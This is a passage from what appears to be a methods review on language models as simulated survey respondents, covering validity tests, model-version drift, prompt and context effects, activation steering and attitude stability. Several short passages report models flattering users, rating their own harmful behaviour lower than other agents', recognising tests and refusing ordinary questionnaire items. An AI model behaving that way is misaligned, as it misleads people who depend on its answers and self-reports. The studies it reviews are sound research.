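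In some pairs, people's answers had hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly the same percentages for both years in 68.5% of these pairs from the International Social Survey Programme, but in only 50.6% of those from the World Values Survey. The pooled figure, 64.5%, was close to the first because the International Social Survey Programme supplied more than three quarters of the pairs. A researcher with only that programme's data would have concluded that the model usually reproduces stable opinions, although it wrongly showed a change in about half of the World Values Survey pairs.

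Neither figure is strong evidence that the model can identify stable opinions, because a model whose answers didn't depend on the year would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3 had the best pooled score of the six models, at 70.1%. It was also the most likely to give identical percentages for both years when opinions had moderately changed (56% of such pairs).

Another finding, that models are less accurate outside Western countries, was strong in one dataset and weak in the other. When opinions had changed a lot, the models were accurate for both years in 35% of World Values Survey pairs from Western countries, but in only 16% of those from the Middle East and North Africa and from South and Southeast Asia. In the International Social Survey Programme, the figure was 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% for the other regions with enough data. That dataset had too few pairs from the Middle East and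 North Africa to check the gap there, which was one of the two largest in the World Values Survey. In both datasets, accuracy fell as the change in opinion grew.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared models on three datasets. One was the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. These are the OpinionQA similarity scores, out of 100, when models stated percentages without being told which group to represent:

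| Model | Wellcome Global Monitor | OpinionQA | World Values Survey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.2 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Mistral Large | 89.4 | 85.0 | 72.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 86.8 | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.8 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 70.6 |

OLMo came last on two datasets and first on the third, each time by a wide margin. Its average is the lowest in the table and doesn't show this reversal. But the reversal could be due to a few unusual questions, because the researchers held out only a tenth of the questions for testing, about four from the World Values Survey.

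Their main aim was to correct the models' answers. For each combination of dataset, model and method, they fitted a regression that moves the model's percentage for an option closer to the human figure. This improved the match in 94.8% of combinations. However, they fitted and tested each correction within the same dataset. The results therefore show that the procedure can work on each of the three datasets, but not that a correction fitted to one survey would improve answers to another.

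Some of the improvement also seems to have little to do with the models. For the five models in the table, 9 of the 15 corrected World Values Survey scores without a named group were exactly 80.3, most likely because the regressions gave every option the same share regardless of the models' answers. One method raised Claude's score from 46.5 to 80.3, but if this explanation is right, replacing Claude's answers with equal shares would have had the same effect.

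Suh and colleagues did test whether an improvement carries over. They trained models further on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel so that the models' probabilities would match the answers of various American groups. Then they tested the models on OpinionQA, which uses other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the GSS, which a different organisation runs. The figures are average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better:

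| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Limit set by human sampling error | 0.031 | 0.033 |

For Llama 3 70B, training reduced the distance by 32% on OpinionQA and 40% on the GSS. If the models had only learned the style of Pew's questions, the improvement should have been smaller on the GSS. This is good evidence that the benefit extends to another American survey, but it doesn't show whether training on American answers would help with Lithuanian ones.

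### Predictions registered before anyone has answered

The strictest external test uses a survey that hasn't happened yet, as Bafna and colleagues did with the Baltimore Area Survey. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions on 8 July 2026, once the questionnaire was final. They also registered six hypotheses about how well the model would rank the new questions, each with a threshold.

Four of the six passed. The two that failed were on the spread of answers and on the gap between conservatives and liberals. The model had also failed on that gap in a pilot with the 2024 survey, where it predicted the direction of the difference correctly on only 12 of 32 questions.

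A ranking can be easy to guess, so it would be useful to register predictions from simple baselines alongside a model's. This ranking wasn't easy to guess, since two statistical methods that used only the previous year's answers ranked the questions by average answer with correlations of 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the model's 0.71. Some of the model's individual predictions were still far off. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had.

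Because this design is a registered test on one survey, it rules out the possibility that the model memorised the results or that its settings were tuned to fit them, but the finding could still depend on unusual questions or an unusual sample. Many of the questions were about local matters in one metropolitan area, and the simulated respondents came from the previous year of the same survey. A conventional test on several surveys therefore protects against different errors than this design does.

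*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* reports a less strict version of this check. The researchers developed their method on polls up to 6 November 2026, then froze it and ran it once on the next two reports from a weekly American poll. Their main findings held. For example, 11 models together were worth 34 people, and the best one alone was worth 33. But the new reports came from a pollster they had already used, and 73 of the 126 questions had appeared in earlier reports.

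Researchers could apply the same design to default answers. They would record a model's answers to a questionnaire before the public has answered it, and register the direction in which they expect the model's answers to differ from the public's.

### What different uses require

How much external testing is enough depends on what the researcher wants to do with the answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, link three kinds of validity to different uses:

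| Intended use | What has to match the human data | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting or filling in a person's answers | Each person's answer | Predictive |
| Describing how opinion is distributed | The average, spread and shape of the distribution | Distributional |
| Comparing groups or studying relationships | The particular differences or relationships under study | Substantive |

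They don't combine the three into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide a failure that matters for a particular use. They tested four models on one European survey about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers most accurately of the four, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. Conventional statistical models trained on the survey's real answers predicted individuals' answers even more accurately, but their predictions varied much less than people's answers did.

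Cummins recommends choosing the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating answers, and showing how the result varies across reasonable settings. If human data are available, a researcher can choose the settings on one part of them and test those settings on another. Cummins also asks why someone who needs human data to check a simulation wouldn't simply collect the data they wanted.

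In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exploring ideas and confirming them. Researchers who use a simulation to choose which hypotheses to test on people can accept fairly rough evidence of accuracy, because testing on people will expose mistakes. If they want to draw conclusions about people from the simulation itself, they can't rely on the model's accuracy in other studies, because its errors may not stay small in the next one. In one comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published studies, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

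For such conclusions, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with a smaller human sample from the study itself. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (person's answer − simulated answer)

The first average covers a large set of simulated respondents, and the second covers the real participants. If a model puts support for a law at 60% across 10,000 profiles and at 57% for 500 real participants, but only 48% of those participants support it, the model overestimates their support by 9 points and the corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51%. This removes the model's average error without assuming that the error was the same in earlier surveys, but it does assume that the 500 people represent the same population as the 10,000 profiles. The simulated answers add more when they closely follow individual differences, though Hullman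 and colleagues warn that the gain may be modest because human behaviour varies so much.

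## How training, context and model version change the answers

A finding can hold on several external datasets and still apply to only one version of one model. Developers retrain their models every few months, and users put different kinds of text before a question. To measure how these differences affect survey answers, researchers keep the questionnaire fixed and change the model or the text that comes before the questions.

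### Eight models on what the world is like

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen gave two questionnaires to eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.3. They call the answers "beliefs" only in the sense that treating a model as having beliefs helps predict its behaviour.

One questionnaire, the Primals Inventory, has 18 statements such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". Each has six possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored 0 to 5. Its norms come from 5,171 adults, mostly Americans who chose to take part.

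| Scale | What a high score means | Human average | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is good overall (reuses 15 of the 18 items) | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 |
| Safe | It is safe and cooperative | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 |
| Enticing | It is beautiful and worth exploring | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 |
| Alive | Events have a purpose | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 |

The other questionnaire, a worldview survey, has 42 questions with 119 answer options on topics such as free will, God and authority. It has no human norms, so it only allows comparisons between models. Each model completed both questionnaires ten times, one item at a time, with no memory of its earlier answers.

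On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four Primals scales, with the largest gap on Alive and the smallest on Enticing. Claude Opus 5, however, scored close to the human mean on every scale but Alive. On the worldview survey, the models agreed with each other in every run on 53 of the 119 options, including those that no model ever chose. They disagreed on others, such as collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed.

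On the Primals Inventory, scores varied least between runs of one model, more between models, and most between people, so the inventory can distinguish between models. Variation between runs was closer to variation between models on the worldview survey. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, and two different models did so on 22%. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs on 5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 21%, so a single changed answer from DeepSeek means little.

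Lopez-Sola and colleagues also paraphrased all 18 Primals items, and the new scale averages correlated with the originals at 0.99. That correlation overstates stability because it pools four scales and every model scored highest on Enticing. Some paraphrases also barely changed the wording. The average difference of 0.15 points is a better measure of stability, and it is still small.

### Before and after post-training

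Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to its post-trained version. The base model's scores for Good, Safe and Alive were within the human range, and its Enticing score was slightly below it. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive and about the same on Enticing. The researchers suggest that a model trained to expect harm in users' requests may describe the world as less safe, but they point out that comparing one pair of models isn't enough to identify the cause.

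Near-random answers from the base model may explain part of this difference. Random answers would average 2.5 on every scale, which is inside the human range for Safe and Alive, just below it for Good, and further below it for Enticing. The base model's pattern was not very different, and its answers varied more between runs. Post-training may therefore have replaced vague answers with definite ones, rather than turning a cheerful outlook into a gloomy one. Counting how often the base model agreed both that the world is "pretty safe" and that it is "a dangerous place" would help test this explanation.

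Plisiecki and colleagues found that their scales don't measure the same thing in base and post-trained models, which is another reason to be cautious with such comparisons.

Other studies look separately at the two usual stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, and then preference optimisation, which trains it on judgements of replies. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changed them much afterwards.

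Models share some tendencies even before post-training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used 96 short prompts, such as "Pick a word", to find the most common answers among 105 models. Among the popular answers to each prompt, base models ranked the most common one first for 56% to 68% of the prompts, compared with 17% by chance. These are word choices, not opinions, but they show that models can agree partly because they learned from similar text.

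Post-training also changes how a model responds to a user's opinions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that, in all four open model families tested, post-training increased agreement with an opinion the user had stated. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference optimisation more than doubled the effect. A questionnaire that hints at the researcher's view may therefore get different answers from a base model and its post-trained version, even if both give the same answers without the hint.

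### Why identity prompts moved one questionnaire more

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested four, each assigning the model an identity in one sentence: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The AI agent and philosopher prompts affected none of the Primals scales, and the two tax accountant prompts had only small effects.

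The worldview answers moved more. The philosopher prompt shifted them towards a spiritual view of reality, and the tax accountant prompt towards hierarchical authority. The tax evader prompt changed the most answers, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to take on that identity.

The researchers suggest that the Primals Inventory measures something like a stable disposition, while answers to the worldview survey depend more on the model's role. However, differences between the questionnaires could also explain the result. Being a philosopher or an accountant implies little about whether most things are boring, but more about whether reality has a spiritual side or whether leaders should make the decisions.

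Scoring also affects how much the results change. A Primals score averages at least five items, so if a prompt moves one of the six Safe items by a full step, the scale changes by only 0.17. The worldview survey scores each option separately, by the share of runs in which the model chose it, so an option can go from 0% to 100% if the model's answer to one question changes in every run. A slight change in the prompt can be enough to switch the answer when the model is almost undecided between two options.

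A fifth prompt set out four contemplative principles, including mindfulness and "boundless care", in 171 words. It moderately raised the Safe and Alive scores and moved more than half of the worldview options. So the Primals scores do respond to a prompt about the nature of the world. The identity test shows that a job title doesn't change them, which is much narrower than showing a stable disposition.

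### After a long conversation

For six of the models, Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages with no set topic. They then placed a finished conversation before each questionnaire item. Scores rose on all four Primals scales, moving closer to the human averages, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

On the worldview survey, the models became less likely to favour mechanistic explanations and more likely to say that truth is relative and nature is conscious. The opening prompt alone had already raised the Primals scores somewhat, so the conversation didn't cause all of the change in them.

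In 21 of the 30 conversations, the models ended up exchanging meditative or symbolic phrases, a pattern that Anthropic had reported in Claude and called "spiritual bliss". Primals scores rose on all four scales after these conversations and on most scales after the other nine. But the two sets came largely from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spiritual content.

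Context can also determine whether a model answers at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 worldview questions in a fresh conversation, but refused all of them when they followed one of its own long conversations.

Ordinary use can also change a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that these beliefs shifted within the early rounds of persuasive conversations. Long, in-depth reading tasks substantially changed Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs but had little effect on those of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Surveys of default answers normally start with an empty conversation, so they may not describe what a user gets after an hour of discussion.

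### One internal feature behind several topics

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for text in which a model affirms that it is conscious and text in which it denies this. They averaged the activations for each kind of text and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model answers makes it more likely to claim consciousness.

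They did this with three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and gave them 95 attitude items from the General Social Survey. The items covered religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. Three of them show the effect, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Item | Unmodified models | With the consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life after death | −0.73 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
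| Belief in God | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Control over one's own life | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The models' response distributions moved closer to the human ones in all five domains. The Kullback-Leibler divergence fell by 0.83 on average, most on values (1.42) and least on freedom (0.60). Kim and colleagues also report that safety training seems to push answers on these subjects away from the human ones.

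One internal change moved the answers to all three items in the table, although none of them mentions AI or machine consciousness. Answers about God, optimism and personal freedom can therefore share a cause that isn't apparent from the questionnaires. If a model gave unusually negative answers on both a religion survey and a well-being survey, someone might count two independent findings when both came from how its developer had trained it to talk about itself. In the earlier formula for the effective number of surveys, this would be a high correlation between errors.

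The result doesn't show that claiming consciousness makes a model's answers more human in general. The same researchers asked people and models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. People gave technology such as cars and televisions 1.86, and the unmodified models gave it 1.88. With the direction added, the models gave it 6.82, and they also rated chatbots, animals, natural objects and humans close to 7.

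This looks like a general shift towards high or positive answers. People also answer many of the survey items positively, so such a shift would bring a model's answers closer to theirs whatever its cause. Some items are worded in reverse, which is evidence against a simple habit of agreeing, but not against a general positive tilt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the claims of consciousness cause the other changes, but answers on separate topics changed together either way.

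### When a model changes under the same name

A company can update a model without renaming it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots rated the same items twice a day for several weeks. When Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus rated presidential actions, the choice of model mattered more than the date. Each chatbot's ratings differed from its own ratings 25 days earlier by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points in absolute value, and from other models' ratings on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The two Opus settings were an exception, with ratings close to each other.

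Mistral was the exception, with its drift rising to about 1.0 points, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found similar jumps on three dates in September and October 2024 in models without internet access, so news could not have caused them. Updates are the likely cause, but the researchers couldn't confirm this.

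To tell whether an update changed a model's answers, a researcher has to know how much those answers vary without one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from the same version. Any difference between them should be noise, and a later difference between versions counts as a change only if it is larger.

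Kaplan's experiments also show why a report should state whether the model reasoned before answering. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, its answers to test questions were much the same whether it had been trained on correct medical advice alone or on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. These were safety questions, not survey items, but a survey run in only one of these settings could miss a similar change.

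An average can also hide a change between releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found similar averages of 5.10 and 4.72, with refusals counted as a neutral 5. But Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservative ones. xAI has withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody can test it further.

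### Ten product lines on one benchmark

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) followed up their Lithuanian workplace study with *Probable but Not Valid*, which tests whether newer models simulate respondents better. They used the same 68 items, 100 employee profiles and scoring for every model release. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the human data. The last column leaves out the indirect effects between scales, the noisiest component of the score.

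| Product line | Earlier release | Newest release | Change | Change without indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 0.79; 4.8: 0.74 | 5.5: 0.61 | −0.13* | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5: 0.74 | 5.5: 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5.5: 0.61 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.51 | −0.10* | −0.10 |
| OpenAI small | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.74 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.62 | −0.12* | −0.03 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5: 0.74 | 3.8: 0.71 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
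| Grok | 4.3: 0.71 | 4.7: 0.61 | −0.10* | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 0.75 | V4.1 Flash: 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Kimi | K2.7 Code: 0.80 | K3: 0.64 | −0.16* | −0.07 |
| Qwen | 3.5 397B: 0.78 | 3.8 Max: 0.72 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| GLM | 5.2: 0.64 | 5.3: 0.70 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

\* Larger than sampling noise. Changes come from unrounded scores and, for Opus, start from 4.8.

The newest release scored lower in eight of the ten model lines, and in five of them the drop was larger than sampling noise. No line clearly improved. Most of the drop for Claude Opus came from the indirect effects, so it is weak evidence about the model itself. The drop for OpenAI's flagship is more convincing because it was still 0.10 when the indirect effects were excluded.

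The comparison has other weaknesses. Three of the lines (DeepSeek, Kimi and OpenAI's small models) also changed size class. The new models were tested months after the old ones, and some ran through different providers. All the scores come from one survey in one language. The evidence is too weak to conclude that newer models are generally worse at simulating people, but it is a good reason not to assume they are better. Lee and Wang found no steady improvement across three Llama releases either.

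The newer models' answers also varied less. The typical spread of their answers to an item was 46% of the human spread, compared with 56% for older models, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, but did not test, that post-training may favour moderate answers, which suits an assistant but not a simulated population. Training on real survey answers may not solve the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a version of Tulu 3 70B trained this way still showed no variation on one World Values Survey item.

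A new version of a model can give nearly the same answers as the old one. Decider v1.1 27B, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text, gave the same rounded answers as its predecessor 98% of the time. Results can also differ under a single model name. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary text model and in this probability format. The text version scored 0.57 on matching the human pattern of correlations between items, and the probability version scored 0.34. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė couldn't verify that both run on the same underlying model.

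### Which findings have outlasted a version

Exact scores, model rankings and answers to single items describe a specific model version in a specific setting. A useful report of these results gives the release, the date, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any text that came before the question. Sensitivity to wording also depends on the model version. GPT-3.5 often reversed its answers when the wording changed, but most of the models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested in 2026 did not.

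Some broader findings have held across model versions. Post-trained models, from text-davinci-003 to those Barmettler tested in 2026, have mostly leaned left on general opinion statements, though not on Barmettler's referendum questions. Models' answers have been closest to those of Western populations in studies starting with Durmus and colleagues' in 2023. Simulated respondents' answers have varied less than human respondents' answers in studies starting with Bisbee and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment.

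The gap between models' and people's answers may grow as models improve. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models from every major provider differed more from a sample of American adults in their moral judgements. The paper describes these results as preliminary because they rest on few questions and one human sample.

Successive versions of a model are no more independent of each other than different models from one developer, and companies also copy what works for their competitors. A result that holds across five releases may therefore have been tested under only one training method. If it depends on that method, it could disappear with the first release trained differently.

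## Whether consistent answers show a stable attitude

Suppose a model supports stricter gun laws more than the public does, and the result holds on several questionnaires, against several human samples and in several versions of the model. A researcher may then want to conclude that the model has a stable attitude, meaning a lasting disposition to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably that shows in more than one kind of response. The argument runs:

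1. The model gives similar answers on different survey instruments.
2. An attitude is the only thing the instruments have in common that could produce those answers.
3. Therefore an attitude explains the answers.

Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent by changing the wording, the questionnaire or the dataset. It is easier to doubt that consistent answers show a stable attitude, because the consistency could also come from the questionnaires' shared format and obvious purpose, or from the model having read a great deal about questionnaires.

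More questionnaires of the same kind add little evidence that a model has an attitude rather than a tendency to pick socially approved answers. Suppose that ten questionnaires would agree with a probability of 0.9 if the model has an attitude, and 0.8 if it only picks socially approved answers. Someone who started at 50% for the attitude should move to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% after seeing them agree. A result from a single task that has a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second would move the same person to 80%.

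### Other reasons for consistent answers

| Rival explanation | Test that separates it from an attitude | Result if there is an attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing or choosing the midpoint | Reversed items, or a scale with no midpoint | Agreement turns into disagreement, and the model still takes the same side |
| Socially desirable answering | A choice between equally respectable answers | The preference remains |
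| Memorised survey text | New items on new topics | The answers still fit the attitude |
| Trained assistant character | The same questions about AI assistants in general | Answers about itself predict its behaviour better |
| Recognition of being tested | Tasks that don't look like a test | The preference shows there too |

A habit of agreeing is the easiest to measure. Take each answer's distance from the midpoint of the scale, and let t be the attitude and a the tendency to agree:

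answer to an item = t + a

answer to its reversal = −t + a

If a model averages 4.2 out of 5 on "gun laws should be stricter" and 3.6 on "gun laws should be less strict", its answers are 1.2 and 0.6 points above the midpoint of 3. Half the difference between these distances is the model's attitude (t), which is 0.3, and half their sum is its tendency to agree with either statement (a), which is 0.9. Three quarters of the apparent support for stricter laws therefore comes from this tendency to agree. In Contreras's scales for chatbot behaviour, ordinary and reversed items differed by at most 0.22 points, although the scales for boldness and verbosity had few reversed items.

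Reversal can't expose a habit of choosing the midpoint, and Khan and colleagues argued that removing the midpoint may create preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a sensible compromise for moral dilemmas. It lets models answer "equal" or "depends", ranks from the remaining answers, and separately reports how often the models stayed neutral.

Socially desirable answering is harder to rule out. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's average extraversion score rose from 3.00 out of 5 with one item per batch to 3.74 with 20, and its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved towards the desirable end by 1.20 human standard deviations.

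The models seem to have reacted to what the items had in common. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as giving it five items at once. Paraphrasing the items didn't reduce the shift. Negating all of them reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations but didn't eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation.

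Four of the five one-item averages were within about a third of a point of the midpoint, so the one-item answers may reflect a tendency to choose the midpoint rather than an unguarded disposition.

Psychologists have a better remedy. They make the respondent choose between two equally flattering statements. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 such pairs. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted scores a lot on ordinary rating scales but much less on the matched pairs, which still largely recovered the intended personalities. The experiment measures only how far models can fake when told to while playing a persona, so it doesn't show how much social desirability affects their default answers.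 The same format could test those answers, for example by asking a model to choose between two gun policies that people consider equally respectable.

Memorised wording is a weak explanation for most of these results, because Salecha and colleagues' paraphrases had little effect and Plisiecki and colleagues' newly written statements produced much the same ranking of models as the original items. A more serious possibility, raised by Lee and Wang's results, is that a model has learned which answers usually go together in people. Researchers can't detect this with new items about guns. They need a topic on which no political camps exist yet, such as an invented dispute between two towns over a reservoir.

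### Answers about itself and answers about assistants

Post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a careful, helpful assistant, and that description could be consistent without containing anything specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models from six developers, running three of them both with and without reasoning. The models predicted how often they would do various things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers then correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates across situations.

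| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

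The last two rows have an advantage because averaging over several models removes noise. The comparison between 0.24 and 0.28 is fairer, and it shows that models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them. They did give more flattering answers about themselves, putting their own rates of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general.

On some of the tests, all models behaved much alike, so there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. The two most informative tests measured whether agents break the policies they work under, and models differed widely on both. Self-predictions did better than general predictions on these tests, but their correlations with behaviour were only 0.11 and 0.22.

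A character shared by many assistants can include real attitudes. If post-training gave every assistant a dislike of gambling that affected its advice, refusals and choices, each one would have that attitude, just as many people raised in one religion share an attitude. A shared character explains consistent answers without an attitude only if it affects nothing beyond how the assistants describe themselves, so questionnaires alone can't settle the question.

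### What unstable answers mean in people

Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether people's survey answers reveal attitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. On one question, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have agreed less. Converse concluded that a minority had real, stable opinions on that question and the rest answered more or less at random.

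Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people whose opinions never changed. Suppose that answers from any two of the three years correlate at 0.40 (an invented figure). If 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% answer at random, the correlation will be 0.40 for every pair of years, as Converse would expect. But if everyone has a fixed opinion and the question measures it with a reliability of 0.40, every correlation will also be 0.40. The standard calculation for three interviews is:

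reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.40 = 0.40

stability of opinion from the first interview to the second = r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.40 / 0.40 = 1

The formula gives Achen's answer because it assumes that everyone has an opinion and that the errors are unrelated. The correlations fit both accounts.

Interviewing each person many more times would help decide between Converse's account, which implies two kinds of people, and Achen's, which implies that everyone wavers. People remember their answers and get bored, but a model can answer the same item a thousand times in fresh conversations. If it always takes the same side on some topics and splits evenly on others, Converse's account fits it better. The researcher should still reword the item between runs.

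In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. They rejected the assumption, behind much of this debate, that a person has one opinion on each issue, which a question measures well or badly. Someone who has just read about a burglary may answer a question about gun laws with self-defence in mind, answer it a week later with school shootings in mind, and be sincere both times.

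This account probably fits language models best. Their training text contains arguments on every side, and the prompt affects which of them influence the answer. The account also explains how a model without a fixed opinion can answer consistently. Surveys usually ask each item in an almost empty conversation, so the same considerations come up every time. The models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested gave different answers after long conversations, as this account predicts. A researcher could test the account with an item about guns by placing accurate facts that favour one side before it, then accurate facts that favour the other, and measuring how much the answer changes.

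### A fair standard for a model

People would fail a strict test of consistency. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice items from Reddit requests for advice and reports a weak link between stated values and chosen actions in both people and models. In a very small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, and the average rating differed by 17.7 points out of 100 between two wordings with the same meaning.

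*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people's broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20, while their stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. A model whose stated intentions correlate with its behaviour at 0.40 is therefore about as consistent as people are.

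The same figure can still be weaker evidence in a model than in a person. A person may act weeks after stating an intention, whereas a model's earlier answers may still be in its context when it acts. A model can also predict its own behaviour from general information about how AI assistants usually behave. The human figure is therefore a reasonable target only if the researcher measures answers and behaviour in separate conversations and shows that the model's answers predict its behaviour better than general knowledge of assistants would.

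### Whether models act as they answer

Kocielnik and colleagues tried both arrangements with 11 models. They asked each model about a specific intention or attitude, such as how carefully it meant to play a card game, and then gave it the task. They calculated correlations within each model, across 54 variations of the settings and prompt.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
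| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For social pressure, the models' questionnaire answers were no longer linked to their behaviour when the questionnaire was given in a separate conversation. The answers were still fairly similar to those given in the same conversation as the behaviour test (a correlation of 0.59), but the models' behaviour in one setup was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The earlier answers had apparently acted as an instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming, and contrast it with a common cause, where something lasting in the model produces both the answer and the behaviour, as they find most clearly for honesty.

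On implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes were associated with more stereotyped responses. The researchers had expected this from studies of people and count it as a form of coherence, but anyone who took the stated intentions at face value would have been misled. When the tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between stated intentions and behavior measured in separate conversations. Big Five personality scores predicted almost none of the behavior, whether it was measured in the same conversation or a separate one.

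Contreras instead compared 25 models with each other. Each model rated itself on five scales and responded to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Self-ratings and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The raters agreed with each other most about caution, but the correlation on that scale was −0.14. Self-ratings of verbosity matched the human ratings somewhat better, but they correlated at only 0.12 with word count.

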